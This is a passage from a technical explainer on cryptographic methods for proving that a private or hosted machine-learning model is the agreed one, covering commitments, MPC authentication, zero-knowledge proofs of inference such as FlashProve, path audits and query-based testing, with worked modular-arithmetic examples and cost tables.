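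To prove that g(5) = −7, the owner shows that g(z) + 7 is divisible by z − 5. With the committed weights, 3 − 2z + 7 equals −2(z − 5), so the quotient is −2. The owner sends the quotient's value at α, again hidden in a curve point, and the servers check the division with one equation. If the owner entered (3, −1) instead, the servers would get −2 at 5. The owner would then have no valid proof, because dividing 3 − 2z + 2 by z − 5 leaves a remainder of −5.

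The commitment and the proof stay the same size however large the model is, but the setup has to be trusted because anyone who kept α could find other weights that match an existing commitment. The commitment would still hide the original weights. Lycklama and colleagues suggest running the setup under MPC or leaving it to the auditor. The published list must also be as long as the model, so 7 billion weights need about 336 GB at 48 bytes per curve point. A large quantum computer could break these commitments, so a hash is safer for records that have to last for decades.

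### How Arc links training, predictions and audits

Lycklama and colleagues use the one-point check in Arc, their framework for auditing private machine learning. Revealing the value 94 also reveals an equation about the weights, and enough such equations would reveal the whole model. The owner therefore adds a secret random number, the mask, and commits to it before the servers draw the point. Arc multiplies the first weight by z instead of 1, which leaves the constant term for the mask alone. If the two shared the constant term, the owner could enter 4 instead of 3 as the first weight, lower the mask by 1, and pass at every point. The extra power of z raises the error bound from (n − 1)/p to n/p, a negligible difference.

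At training time, each data owner commits to its dataset, and the training servers check the data it enters against this commitment. The servers then train the model, jointly commit to it and to the random choices made in training, and sign all the commitments. The model owner receives the model and the signed commitments. Because the servers compute the commitment to the model, the model owner cannot build a dishonest one.

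A prediction takes five steps:

1. The client sends the servers the commitment of the model it wants and enters its input.
2. The owner sends the signed training record and enters the model. The servers stop if the record contains a different commitment from the client's.
3. The owner and the servers run the one-point check on the weights.
4. The servers compute the prediction, commit to the input and the prediction, and jointly sign the commitments.
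5. The owner adds its own signature. The client receives the prediction with a receipt, and checks the signatures and commitments in it.

As with hashes, the client must take the right commitment from its contract or a regulator's certificate.

The receipt contains commitments to the training data, the training randomness, the model, the input and the prediction, along with the signatures. In a later audit, the client shows the receipt and re-enters its input and prediction, the model owner re-enters the model, and the data owners re-enter their datasets. A new group of servers checks these values against the commitments and then runs an agreed test, for example whether small changes to the input would have changed the prediction. If a value does not match its commitment, the servers learn who supplied it.

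These guarantees require at least one honest server in every phase that uses secure computation, and at least one honest party among the data owners, model owners and clients. The experiments used three servers and a type of protocol that needs two of them to be honest. A company that controls all the servers can sign any result. A client could instead take part in the computation, but Lycklama and colleagues expect two-party protocols to have higher overhead.

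Most commercial owners train their models outside MPC. For these models, Arc requires a zero-knowledge proof that the training was correct, which is much harder than checking weights. A client that only wants to rule out substitution can skip this proof. Instead, a regulator can sign a polynomial commitment to the finished model, and the servers can run the one-point check against it.

### Measured costs

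Lycklama and colleagues compared their check with SHA3-256 and with the commitments of Cerebro, an earlier platform for joint training under MPC. Cerebro commits to each number separately, then checks a random combination of them. The table gives the time each method adds to a full training run, including the check of the training data. The three servers shared a fast local network and ran a protocol with malicious security. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the training times and some of the larger overheads from shorter runs.

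| Model | Parameters | Training alone | Arc adds | SHA3-256 adds | Cerebro's method adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3,000 | 14.7 minutes | 14.4 seconds | 16.8 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| LeNet (digits) | 431,000 | 14.6 hours | 3.9 minutes | 5.6 hours | 22.6 hours |
| AlexNet variant (photographs) | 3.9 million | 5.3 days | 13.3 minutes | 19.1 hours | 1.3 weeks |
| BERT (text) | 85 million | 4.2 weeks | 28.9 minutes | 2.9 days | 38.2 weeks |

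A single prediction takes much less computation than training, so the check accounts for a larger share of the total time. Lycklama and colleagues report that Arc adds from a few seconds to a few minutes (for BERT), at least ten times as long as the prediction itself. With SHA3-256, one prediction from the photograph classifier takes over thirty hours on a simulated long-distance network. If Arc's time grows in proportion to the number of weights, each check of a 7-billion-parameter model would take hours.

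Arc claims to be up to 10,000 times faster and a million times more compact than the alternatives. The size comparison is with Cerebro's method, which needs 5 GB of storage for the photograph classifier and 11 GB for BERT. Arc's receipts take 720 bytes per prediction, slightly more than the 608 bytes with SHA3-256.

Converting shares accounts for 35% to 66% of the overhead at prediction time. Inference protocols often compute modulo 2^64 because this is fast, but the one-point check is unreliable there. For example, adding 2^63 to the coefficient of z doesn't change the polynomial's value at any even point. The servers therefore split each weight into bits and reassemble it modulo a large prime. The general method that Lycklama and colleagues describe requires up to 65 AND gates for a 64-bit weight with two servers, or about one per bit. This is twice as many as the indexed hash functions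 of Agrawal and colleagues use, though some protocols allow a more efficient conversion.

Lycklama and colleagues did not time an indexed hash, which is also far faster than SHA3-256, so Arc's speed advantage over the best hash-based check may be small. If so, Arc's main advantage is that a single check catches practically every swap.

### Inputs signed by a third party

A regulator could also sign the weights themselves. *Compute, but Verify* (Dutta, Ganesh et al., 2024) adds such authentication to honest-majority protocols based on secret sharing. Verifying a signature inside MPC is slow, so the paper's method verifies it outside, which leaves the problem of showing that the signed weights are the ones that enter the computation. The paper points out that earlier schemes for certified inputs need an additional check for this. One such scheme, in *LSS Homomorphisms and Applications to Secure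 Signatures, Proactive Secret Sharing* (Aranha, Dalskov et al., 2020), efficiently converts shares of numbers into shares of points on an elliptic curve.

Dutta and colleagues have the servers build the proof from the same shares that they later compute with. In the simplest case, the curve point w·h is public and the servers hold shares of w. For example, if w = −2, server A could hold the share 17 and server B the share 82, which add up to −2 modulo 101. The servers pick random numbers, say 10 and 20, and publish these multiplied by h. They then receive a random challenge, say 3. A answers with 10 + 3·17 = 61, and B with 20 + 3·82, which is 64 modulo 101. The answers add up to 24 modulo 101, which matches 30 + 3·(−2) = 24. If B held 83, the sum would be 27 and the check would fail. Anyone can make this comparison on the curve without learning w or the random numbers. To prove that the authority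 signed the shared weights, the servers use a more elaborate proof of the same kind.

In this simple version, one dishonest server can make an honest owner fail by sending a wrong answer. Dutta and colleagues therefore use redundant shares, which let the verifiers correct wrong answers from a small enough minority of servers.

In a test with three parties and a dataset of 500 rows and 10 columns, the computation took 33 seconds without authentication and 273 seconds with signature checks inside MPC. The proof added 5.7 seconds and 14.4 kB of communication.

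It is less clear whether the method would work for neural networks. In the first version of the work, Dutta, Ganesh and colleagues (2022) wrote that the computation grows in proportion to the size of the input, but their prototype's running time grew faster. With three parties, authentication took 18 seconds for 10,000 numbers, 65 seconds for 20,000 and 246 seconds for 40,000. Authenticating the 3.9 million weights of Arc's photograph classifier would take about 7 hours if the time grew in proportion from the largest test, and almost four weeks if it quadrupled each time the number of weights doubled.

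A signature, like the certificates for hashed models, shows that an authority vouches for the input, but not that the input is the model the client asked for. The most efficient solution is for the authority to sign the short polynomial commitment. The client and the servers can then verify the signature outside MPC, which takes about a millisecond, and run only the one-point check inside it.

### Keeping shared weights fixed

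As with hashing, a slow check is practical only if the servers reuse the checked shares for many predictions. Lycklama and colleagues note that Arc allows this. A three-minute check spread over 10,000 predictions adds 18 milliseconds to each.

Many protocols use authentication codes to stop anyone from altering the shares undetected. *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption*, by Damgård, Pastro and colleagues, introduced an influential example called SPDZ, which tolerates any number of malicious parties as long as one is honest. The servers hold shares of a secret key, of each weight, and of each weight multiplied by the key. If the key is 37 and the weight is −2, the product is −74, or 27 modulo 101. If B adds 1 to its share of the weight, the weight becomes −1 and the product should be −37, or 64. B would then have to add 37 to its share of the product, but it does not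 know the key. Its chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 101 in this example, which is why SPDZ needs a large field.

*Committed MPC* (Frederiksen, Pinkas and Yanai, 2018) uses commitments instead of these codes. Each server gives every other server a commitment to its own shares, and the servers compute on the commitments alongside the shares. A server that changes a share cannot open the final commitment correctly, so the others detect the change. To stop a server from giving different servers commitments to different values, they open a few random combinations of the commitments and compare them. The protocol tolerates any number of malicious servers as long as one is honest, and it works in small fields, even on single bits. Other protocols can use the committed values directly, so a check against the agreed model could build on them.

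Neither method includes such a check. To enter a weight in Committed MPC, the owner privately learns a random number that the servers have already committed to, and publishes the difference between this number and the weight. If the random number is 60, the owner publishes 39 to enter −2 and 40 to enter −1. The other parties cannot tell which weight the owner chose, and the protocol then protects a wrong weight in the same way as the right one.

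Whether authentication codes keep the weights fixed from one session to the next depends on what the servers keep:

| Event | Do the codes reveal it? |
|---|---|
| One server alters a share during a session | Yes |
| One server alters a stored share between sessions, and the others keep their shares, codes and key | Yes, when the servers next check the codes |
| The owner enters different weights for a new session | No, because the new weights receive valid codes |
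| New servers take over the shares | Only if the handover checks the old codes and creates new ones for the same values |
| All servers agree to alter the weights | No, because together they know the key |

Also, only the servers can check the codes. A client that holds no part of the key has to trust that at least one server is honest and would report a failed check.

Lycklama and colleagues designed Arc without long-term shares because the servers would have to store them, refresh them regularly, and sometimes pass them to new servers. Refreshing replaces the shares without changing the secret, so that an attacker cannot combine shares stolen at different times. After a refresh or a handover, the servers can repeat the one-point check against the original commitment. In principle, they can do this without the owner, because the value at the random point and the quotient in the proof are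 both linear in the weights, so each server can compute its part of the proof from its own shares.

### Checking every prediction or only disputed ones

The alternative is to audit only after somebody complains, as Cerebro does for joint training. Each participant commits to its dataset, and the computation checks the data against the commitments before training begins. If the model later behaves suspiciously, a participant can request an audit, in which all participants enter their data again. A failed authentication code does not reveal who caused the failure, so a third-party auditor runs a separate computation with each participant. The auditor does not see the data, but it must follow the protocol and not collude with any participant.

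Liao and colleagues point out that a participant in this procedure can claim to have lost its data. The others can't prove that it is lying, because the data can't be recovered from a commitment. Cerebro's rules treat any participant who fails to complete the audit as malicious. This removes the benefit of lying but also punishes a participant whose disk failed. The excuse is less plausible from an owner that is still selling predictions from the model. A contract can also require the owner to keep a backup and count a missing model as a breach.

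Liao and colleagues also criticise how long the checks take. Checking the commitments for 27,000 records takes 4.5 days one by one and 2.23 hours in a batch. The batch version raises a false alarm if the same records are in a different order. A one-point check has the same limitation because each weight's position determines its power of z. If an owner reorders a network's neurons along with their connections, the network's predictions stay the same but it fails the check.

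In private inference, an audit after a complaint must compare the model with its commitment and also compare the agreed model's prediction with the one the client received, as in the design of Kilbertus and colleagues. If the audit checked only the commitment, an owner who used (3, −1) for the prediction could enter the agreed model, (3, −2), and pass. Comparing the predictions would reveal the switch, because the agreed model gives 10 and the client received 11. The client therefore needs a signed record of both its input and its prediction, such as Arc's receipt. Without one, the owner could deny having sent the 11, and a dishonest client could falsely claim to have received it.

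Random audits can expose a swapped model even if no client complains. If clients audit a random 1% of predictions, chosen after the owner has signed them, they have a 95% chance of catching an owner who swaps the model in 300 predictions. The chance of catching a single swapped prediction is only 1%, and the client may have acted on it before the audit. Predictions about loans or diagnoses therefore justify a check before the client receives them, while random audits may be enough for a service that answers thousands of low-stakes requests.

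## Zero-knowledge proofs that a committed model produced the output

A company that controls all of Arc's servers can sign any result, and an audit after a complaint exposes a swapped model only if somebody complains. A proof of inference avoids both problems. The provider runs the model normally on its own machines, then proves in zero knowledge that weights matching its published commitment produce this output from this input. In the running example, an owner who uses (3, −1) instead of (3, −2) cannot produce a valid proof, and neither can a server that skips a multiplication and returns 12.

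These proofs take far more computing time than the prediction itself. In their basic form they also give the client no privacy, because the provider needs the input to build the proof.

### Turning a network into equations

The provider, or prover, first commits to the weights. It then runs the network and records the input, the result of every layer, and the output. Each layer has equations that relate its input to its result. For a linear layer with weights W, input x and result y, the equation is y = Wx. The prover has to show that its record satisfies all the equations with the committed weights, starts with the client's input, and ends with the output the client received.

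This scheme suits linear layers but not the steps between them, such as the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Proof systems usually work with whole numbers modulo a prime, where "negative" has no natural meaning, so expressing ReLU directly means splitting each number into bits. Many systems instead use a lookup, in which the prover shows that each pair of input and result appears in a public table.

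Fractions cause a similar difficulty. The prover multiplies every weight by a fixed scale and rounds it to a whole number, so with a scale of 256, 0.37 becomes 95. Multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scales, so the prover must round again after each layer and prove that it rounded correctly. The proof covers the rounded model, which can give slightly different answers from the original.

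### Sum-check on a small matrix product

A client cannot check y = Wx by recomputing it, because the client does not know W. Even with public weights, recomputing every layer would take as much work as running the model. The sum-check method reduces a long sum of products to one product at a random point.

Suppose a layer has two outputs, with weights (3, −2) for the first and (1, 5) for the second. On the input (4, 1), the outputs are 10 and 9. All arithmetic is again modulo 101.

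1. The client picks a random number, say 2, and adds twice the second output to the first, which gives 10 + 2·9 = 28. Mixing the two rows of weights in the same way gives (5, 8). The claim about two outputs has become a single claim, 5·4 + 8·1 = 28.
2. The prover draws a line through each pair of numbers. The line 5 + 3z equals 5 at z = 0 and 8 at z = 1, and the line 4 − 3z equals 4 and 1. Their product is s(z) = 20 − 3z − 9z². The prover sends this polynomial, and the client checks that s(0) + s(1) = 20 + 8 = 28.
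3. The client picks another random number, say 5, and computes s(5) = −220, which is 83 modulo 101. This should equal the product of the two lines at 5. The client works out the input line itself and gets −11. The prover shows from its commitment that the weight line equals 20 there, much as in Arc's one-point check. The product is −220, so the client accepts.

Suppose the provider instead ran the layer with −1 in place of −2 and returned 11 and 9. The mixture is then 29, so the provider must send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 29. The polynomial for the weights it actually ran, 20 + z − 12z², meets this condition. But at z = 5 it equals −275, or 28 modulo 101, while the committed weights still give 83, so the client rejects. A false polynomial agrees with the true one at no more than two points, so the cheat goes undetected at this step with probability at most 2/101. Real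 systems use fields so large that this probability is negligible.

As in Arc's check, the prover must send its polynomial before it learns the random point.

Each round of sum-check halves the number of terms, so longer sums take more rounds. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, but sum-check needs only 12 rounds, each with one quadratic polynomial.

In a deeper layer, the client does not know the input line either, because it comes from an earlier layer's result. The value −11 then becomes a new claim about that result, and the parties repeat sum-check one layer further back at a time until they reach the client's own input. This method is the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.

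Two additions turn the exchange into a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without talking to the prover. The prover masks its messages with random numbers, for the same reason as in Arc. It also derives the client's random numbers itself, by hashing everything it has sent so far. A cheating prover can change its messages and hash again to get different numbers, but each attempt has only a negligible chance of success.

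### From SafetyNets to zkLLM

SafetyNets (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) applied the sum-check protocol to small neural networks. It replaced ReLU with squaring, which is a polynomial and needs no lookup table. The client had to know the weights, so SafetyNets suited a client outsourcing its own model, but not an owner who wants to keep the model secret from the client.

Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM (2024) hides the weights and handles a transformer's non-linear steps with lookups. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, zkLLM takes around 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with up to 13 billion parameters. The same paper puts the usual overhead of such proofs at a thousand times or more and concludes that full proofs for machine-learning models still appear infeasible.

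noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reports a proving time of 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core. At that speed, proving a 500-token answer would take almost 21 hours. In August 2026 the company Attestable announced that it had made such proofs practical. According to noze, Attestable's technical post lists two limitations as temporary, a window of 16,000 tokens and whole-number rounding of the matrix multiplications, and labels the benchmarks as alpha results.

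### FlashProve

FlashProve has greatly reduced the work of proving inference, and for a much larger model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced it in November as the work of its Frontier Red Team with researchers at institutions including EPFL and MIT. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of these for each token, and the prover's work grows with that smaller number.

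The provider commits to the weights once, and every client downloads the commitment. For each request, the provider runs the model as usual and later produces the proof on a graphics processor (GPU). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) give the following measurements for a single Nvidia H100 with 24 processor cores.

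| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, enough for roughly 16 million requests |
| Commitment that each client downloads | 6.5 MB |
| Proving 24 requests together | 111 tokens per second |
| Proving one request alone | 17 tokens per second |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
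| GPU time compared with running the model | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number when it works in batches, which makes it more than 5,000 times as fast, although the two systems may have run on different hardware.

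The headline speed measures throughput rather than waiting time. A batch of 24 full-length requests takes 221 to 226 seconds, so each client waits almost four minutes for a proof. A single request takes about one minute but uses the GPU much less efficiently. Batches of 64 have slightly higher throughput, at 123 tokens per second, but Razzaq notes that the project's performance guide lists them as unreliable on cards with 80 GB of memory.

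Checking a proof needs no GPU and no access to the weights. The single-threaded time matters most, because it means a client with an ordinary computer can do the check. But 17 to 21 seconds and almost 19 MB is still a lot for a reply of a few kilobytes of text.

#### Proving only some requests

Few providers will prove every reply, because proving one takes 72 times as much GPU time as generating it. But FlashProve can build a proof after the reply is generated, so it suits the random audits described earlier. Proving one signed reply in 1,000 would add between 7% and 9% to the provider's GPU time and give clients a 95% chance of catching a provider that swapped the model in 3,000 replies. The contract would again have to treat a missing proof as a breach.

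The limit of 16 million requests per commitment also matters for large services. One GPU would take almost five years to prove that many, but a thousand GPUs would need less than two days. Once it reaches the limit, the provider has to publish a new commitment and could commit to a different model. Clients would need evidence that the old and new commitments contain the same weights, such as a regulator's signature on both.

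A commitment to secret weights does not identify the model they belong to. If the weights are public, an auditor can recompute the commitment from its own copy, provided the owner shares any random values used. If the weights are secret, an outside evaluator can require proofs while it tests the model, then publish the commitment used to verify them. Constantin lists this among the intended uses, because evaluators currently cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one clients get.

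#### Limits on context, decoding and arithmetic

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request. This is enough for a short question and answer but not for a contract, a long medical history or the working memory of an AI agent.

A proof of inference has to account for decoding, the step that picks the next token from the model's scores. If the provider always takes the highest-scoring token, the committed weights determine the reply. Most services instead draw the token at random, which makes almost any reply possible under almost any model. The proof must therefore cover the random numbers as well, and the provider must not be free to choose them. Otherwise, it could privately try thousands of random seeds and pick the reply that suits it best, and every step of the proof would still be correct.

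The arithmetic has to match too. FlashProve measured proving on a public version of Maverick with 4-bit weights, but compared the cost with that of a version that uses 8-bit numbers. For the purposes of a contract, these are different models, so a client that pays for the 8-bit version needs a proof about that version.

#### The gap between the theorem and the code

Anthropic's AI model Claude helped build FlashProve. Constantin reports that Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Lean proofs cover zero knowledge and soundness, the property that nobody can feasibly get a false statement accepted.

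The release contains two programs for checking proofs. The Lean program is slow and serves as a reference. The theorem shows that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness result. The C++ program is for daily use. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the C++ program is free of ordinary bugs. It is weaker evidence that the program would withstand an attacker, who would look for malformed proofs of a kind the tests did not include. In a dispute over a high-stakes decision, running the Lean program as well would be sensible.

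According to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. A person has to read the Lean statements and compare them, because a computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions but not that the definitions describe Llama 4 Maverick. The release includes a visualiser to help with this comparison.

The program that produces the proofs has no formal guarantee. This is a greater risk for the model's owner than for clients. A sound checker rejects false proofs however the prover made them, but a prover that masks its messages badly could leak information about the weights.

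FlashProve makes the conservative choice of relying on hash functions rather than the elliptic curves behind KZG commitments, so it needs no trusted setup. Razzaq reports that Anthropic expects it to withstand quantum computers.

#### The provider sees the prompt

FlashProve does not provide private inference, because the provider runs the model on the plaintext prompt and uses every intermediate value to build the proof. "Zero-knowledge" here means that the client learns nothing about the weights. If a hospital sends a patient's record to a provider that uses FlashProve, the hospital can be sure which model processed the record, but the provider can see the record.

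Researchers have tried to close this gap by combining proofs with two-party computation, by having several servers produce the proof from shares, and by proving statements about encrypted data.

### Conan: proving accuracy, then computing in private

*Conan* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines zero-knowledge proofs with two-party computation for one client and one server. The server first commits to its model and proves that the model reaches the claimed accuracy on a test set the client chose. The two parties then run private inference on the committed weights. The protocol keeps the client's later queries secret from the server and the weights secret from the client.

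The commitment works like the authentication codes in SPDZ, except that only the client holds the key. Suppose the client's key is 37 and the client picks the random number 50 for one weight. A joint protocol gives the server a tag equal to 50 plus 37 times the weight, without showing the weight to the client. For the weight −2, the tag is −24, or 77 modulo 101. To replace the weight with −1 later, the server would need the tag 13, but it knows neither 37 nor 50, so it can only guess.

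#### What the accuracy proof adds

Conan lets the client check the model's quality itself, whereas the earlier methods leave this to a regulator. Because the server commits to the weights before the test, it cannot tailor them to the test set.

A test set gives only an estimate of a model's accuracy. If the true accuracy is 95%, the score on 1,000 random examples will usually fall between about 93.6% and 96.4%. A server could therefore commit to a slightly weaker model than it advertised and have a fair chance of passing, but it could not pass the test with one model and answer queries with another.

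Conan also does not show that the committed model is the one a regulator signed. In principle, the client and the server could check this by evaluating the weight polynomial at one public point. The value there is a linear combination of the weights, so each party can compute its side of the value's tag without communicating. They could then compare the value with the regulator's polynomial commitment, if both systems used the same field.

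#### How the two techniques fit together

Two-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs are hard to combine because a prover normally knows all the values its proof is about, but in two-party computation the intermediate values exist only as shares, so neither party knows them. Chen and colleagues solve this by splitting each multiplication of shared values into two multiplications of unshared values. The server can then use an efficient zero-knowledge proof to show that it did its part correctly.

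Conan uses garbled circuits for non-linear steps such as ReLU. The client encrypts the circuit and the server evaluates it, because a party that only evaluates a garbled circuit cannot produce a valid encoding of any result except the correct one.

These checks protect privacy as well as correctness. Chen and colleagues point out that a server can steal the client's input by deviating from an ordinary private inference protocol, while still returning answers that look right.

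Conan needs up to 163 times less communication and up to 67 times less computation than general-purpose protocols with malicious security, though the typical improvement is between one and two orders of magnitude. Much of the improvement comes from assuming that only the server may cheat and that the client follows the protocol. This assumption is reasonable for a hospital under contract but not for anonymous customers. A client that garbled a different circuit than agreed might extract information about the weights.

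An outsider cannot check anything in Conan. The client knows the key, so it could compute the tag 13 for the weight −1 itself and falsely accuse the server of having used that weight, and a court would have no reason to believe either side. The server also makes a separate commitment to each client, so it could use different models for different clients, as long as each model passed that client's accuracy test.

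### Proofs that several servers produce together

In the shared-weights setting, no single server knows the model or the input, so no server can write a proof alone, but the servers can produce one together. In *Confidential and Verifiable Machine Learning Delegations on the Cloud* (Wu, Homsi and Zhang), the servers compute the prediction under MPC and then run the prover of a GKR-style proof, also under MPC. The user combines the shares of the result and checks the proof.

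Sum-check suits this arrangement because much of the prover's work is linear, so each server can do that part on its own shares. In the earlier example, server A held 40 and 17 as its shares of the weights (3, −2), and server B held 64 and 82. The line through the two weights is 3 − 5z, which at the random point 5 equals −22, or 79 modulo 101. Server A evaluates the line through its own shares at the same point, 40 + 5·(17 − 40), and gets 26 modulo 101. Server B computes 64 + 5·(82 − 64) and gets 53. The two results add up to 79, and the servers exchanged no messages to get them. They need to communicate only where the proof multiplies two secret values.

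Matrix multiplication benefits most. Multiplying two secret m × m matrices takes about m³ multiplications by the ordinary method. Once the servers have the product, the proof adds computation that grows only with m² and communication that grows only with m. In the matrix multiplication experiments, the proof took 2% of the total time.

In Wu and colleagues' tests of complete networks, one prediction and its proof took 2.6 seconds with a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. LeNet, an early image classifier with two convolution layers and three dense ones, took 288 seconds across three servers. Wu and colleagues report speed-ups of 88 and 74.8 times over collaborative zkSNARKs, Ozdemir and Boneh's earlier method for producing a proof from shares. A 7-billion-parameter language model is more than ten thousand times larger than LeNet, so the method is far from usable for chat.

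#### When all the servers collude

Malicious security under MPC normally fails when every server is corrupt. A joint proof still guarantees that the result is correct, because the colluding servers are in the same position as a single dishonest prover, which the proof system is designed to guard against. The servers can still pool their shares and reconstruct both the model and the input, so privacy is lost.

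Wu and colleagues use KZG commitments, so this guarantee fails if the colluding servers also ran the trusted setup and kept its secret number, which would let them forge proofs. The user also has to compare the commitment to the weights with one made before the computation. Otherwise, the servers could commit to whatever shares they hold at the time, and the proof would show only that some model produced the output, not that it was the agreed one.

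Such a proof, unlike the tags in Conan, can convince people who took no part in the computation. Wu and colleagues suggest that a client could post it on a blockchain without revealing the model or the data. They credit Kanjalkar and colleagues' work on auditable MPC with the idea of proving an MPC result to third parties even when every participant is malicious.

### Proofs about encrypted computation

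Homomorphic encryption would remove the need for several servers. A single server would compute on the encrypted prompt and prove that it applied the committed weights. Privacy wouldn't depend on the server being honest, because only the client would have the key. Anyone with the encrypted prompt and the encrypted result could check the proof without learning what the client asked.

The drawback is that the proof's overhead multiplies the overhead of encrypted inference, and both are large. Pal and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption and MPC each add significant overhead to ordinary inference. In common schemes, a ciphertext consists of polynomials with thousands of coefficients, so one encrypted multiplication requires many thousands of ordinary ones. The server must also take extra steps to keep the random noise in the ciphertexts under control, and the proof has to cover all of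 this work. If FlashProve's factor of 72 carried over unchanged, which is optimistic, the server would need 72 times the computing time of encrypted inference, not of ordinary inference.

Wu and colleagues judged in 2024 that such combinations were still mainly theoretical and could not scale even to the small networks in their own experiments.

The methods differ in what survives when every server is dishonest and in who can check the result:

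| Method | Who can see the prompt | Can dishonest servers pass off a wrong output? | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof by the provider (FlashProve) | The client and the provider | No | Yes, given the prompt and reply |
| Accuracy proof and two-party inference (Conan) | The client | No | No |
| Joint proof from shares | The client, and the servers if all of them collude | No, if the setup was honest | Yes |
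| Proof about encrypted data | The client | No | Yes, for the encrypted result |

Every entry in the third column assumes that the client checks the proof against the right commitment and that the proof software has no serious flaws. Experience with deployed proof systems suggests that the second assumption can't be taken for granted.

### Checking only part of the computation

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* checks a random path through the network instead of proving every step. The server records the value of every neuron during a run and commits to the record with a Merkle tree. The client then picks a random neuron in the output layer. The server opens the neuron's value, the values that feed into it, and the weights that connect them, and the client recomputes the neuron. The client then picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats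 the check until it reaches the input. This cuts the server's extra work from minutes to milliseconds, but the proofs are moderately larger than conventional ones.

Following a path works better than checking isolated neurons. In the experiments, a substituted model usually produced noticeably different values only in the later layers, so a random check in an early layer would often pass. A path always includes the later layers and ends at the client's real input, which the server cannot change.

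The experiments covered the image classifier ResNet-18 and Llama-2-7B. When the server ran a model with very different behaviour, the path check always detected it. The researchers also tried to forge convincing records, for example by using gradient descent to search for intermediate values that would lead to a chosen wrong output. None of these attempts escaped detection. However, the experiments cover only the attacks that the researchers thought of, and they conjecture but do not prove that forging a record is hard.

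#### Small changes slip through

The path check provides only the "other-model soundness" described earlier, and it tends to miss small changes. Suppose the server changes one weight and runs everything else correctly. Only the neuron that uses this weight breaks the equations, because all later neurons correctly process the altered value. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, a random path passes through the faulty one with a probability of about 1 in 4,096, so auditing 1,000 requests would expose the change only about 22% of the time. The method is therefore a poor choice for enforcing a fairness certificate, but it is much better suited to catching a provider that replaces a large model with a cheap one.

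The method also exposes the model, because each opened neuron reveals all the weights that lead into it. If the paths are random, a client would see every row of weights in a 4,096-neuron layer after about 36,000 paths. This does no harm when the weights are public. For secret weights, the paper discusses adding zero knowledge, which would lose some of the time saved.

#### A cheaper check for public weights

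With public weights, a client can stop after the first step of the matrix example. It picks a secret random number once, say 2, and uses it to mix the rows of weights into (5, 8). For each later input, it mixes the outputs the same way and checks that the result equals the mixed weights times the input. For the input (4, 1), both equal 28. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, this check takes about 8,000 multiplications, while recomputing the layer takes 16.8 million. The check is a version of a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s.

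Unlike checking random paths, this test catches a changed weight with near certainty whenever the change affects the layer's output. However, the server has to send the client all the intermediate values, and the client has to recompute the non-linear steps. The client must also keep its random number secret, because a server that knew it could choose errors that cancel out. An outsider who did not see the client pick the number has no reason to trust the result.

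#### Two servers and a referee

Another saving is possible if two servers run the same request and at least one is honest. If their answers agree, the client accepts. If not, the servers compare records at the halfway point, then at the middle of the half where the disagreement began, and so on until they find the first step on which they differ. The client recomputes only this step to find out which server was wrong. For a computation with a billion steps, the search takes about 30 rounds.

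*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* includes a protocol of this kind. It needs no statistical assumption about how neural networks behave, and it catches a change to a single weight if the change alters the answer. However, it requires running the model twice, and the client must trust the two servers not to collude. The servers must also produce identical numbers when both are honest. Different GPUs can round differently, so the servers need to agree on the exact order of the arithmetic, or an honest server may lose a dispute because of a rounding difference.

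## Mathematical limits of testing a hidden model with queries

A client with no proof or commitment to check can still test the model by sending it queries and examining the answers. This behavioural test needs no cryptography beyond the private inference itself, but it supports weaker conclusions because the client sees the model's answers to only some inputs and does not see its weights.

### Same weights or same answers

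Different weights can compute exactly the same function. Suppose a network has one ReLU neuron with incoming weights (3, −2) and an outgoing weight of 1. On the input (4, 1) it gives 10. If the owner doubles the incoming weights to (6, −4) and halves the outgoing weight, the network still gives 20 · ½ = 10, and its output is also unchanged on every other input. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains that reordering neurons and, in some networks, flipping signs also leave the function unchanged. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which a network's function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling.

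So even a client that knew the answer to every possible question could not be sure that the owner used the agreed weights. This rarely matters to someone who pays for predictions. It matters more that nobody can ask every question. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) counts a served language model as equal to a reference copy if both give the same distribution of responses to every prompt. But a test covers only a sample of prompts, so a pass shows at most that the two models behave alike on prompts of that kind.

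### How many tests it takes

Suppose a substitute model gives a different answer from the agreed model on a fraction e of inputs. The tester picks inputs at random and knows the agreed model's answer to each. One test misses the substitute with probability 1 − e, so n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.001, 1,000 tests all miss the substitute 37% of the time.

| Inputs on which the substitute differs | Tests for a 95% chance of detection | Tests for a 99% chance |
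|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14 | 21 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
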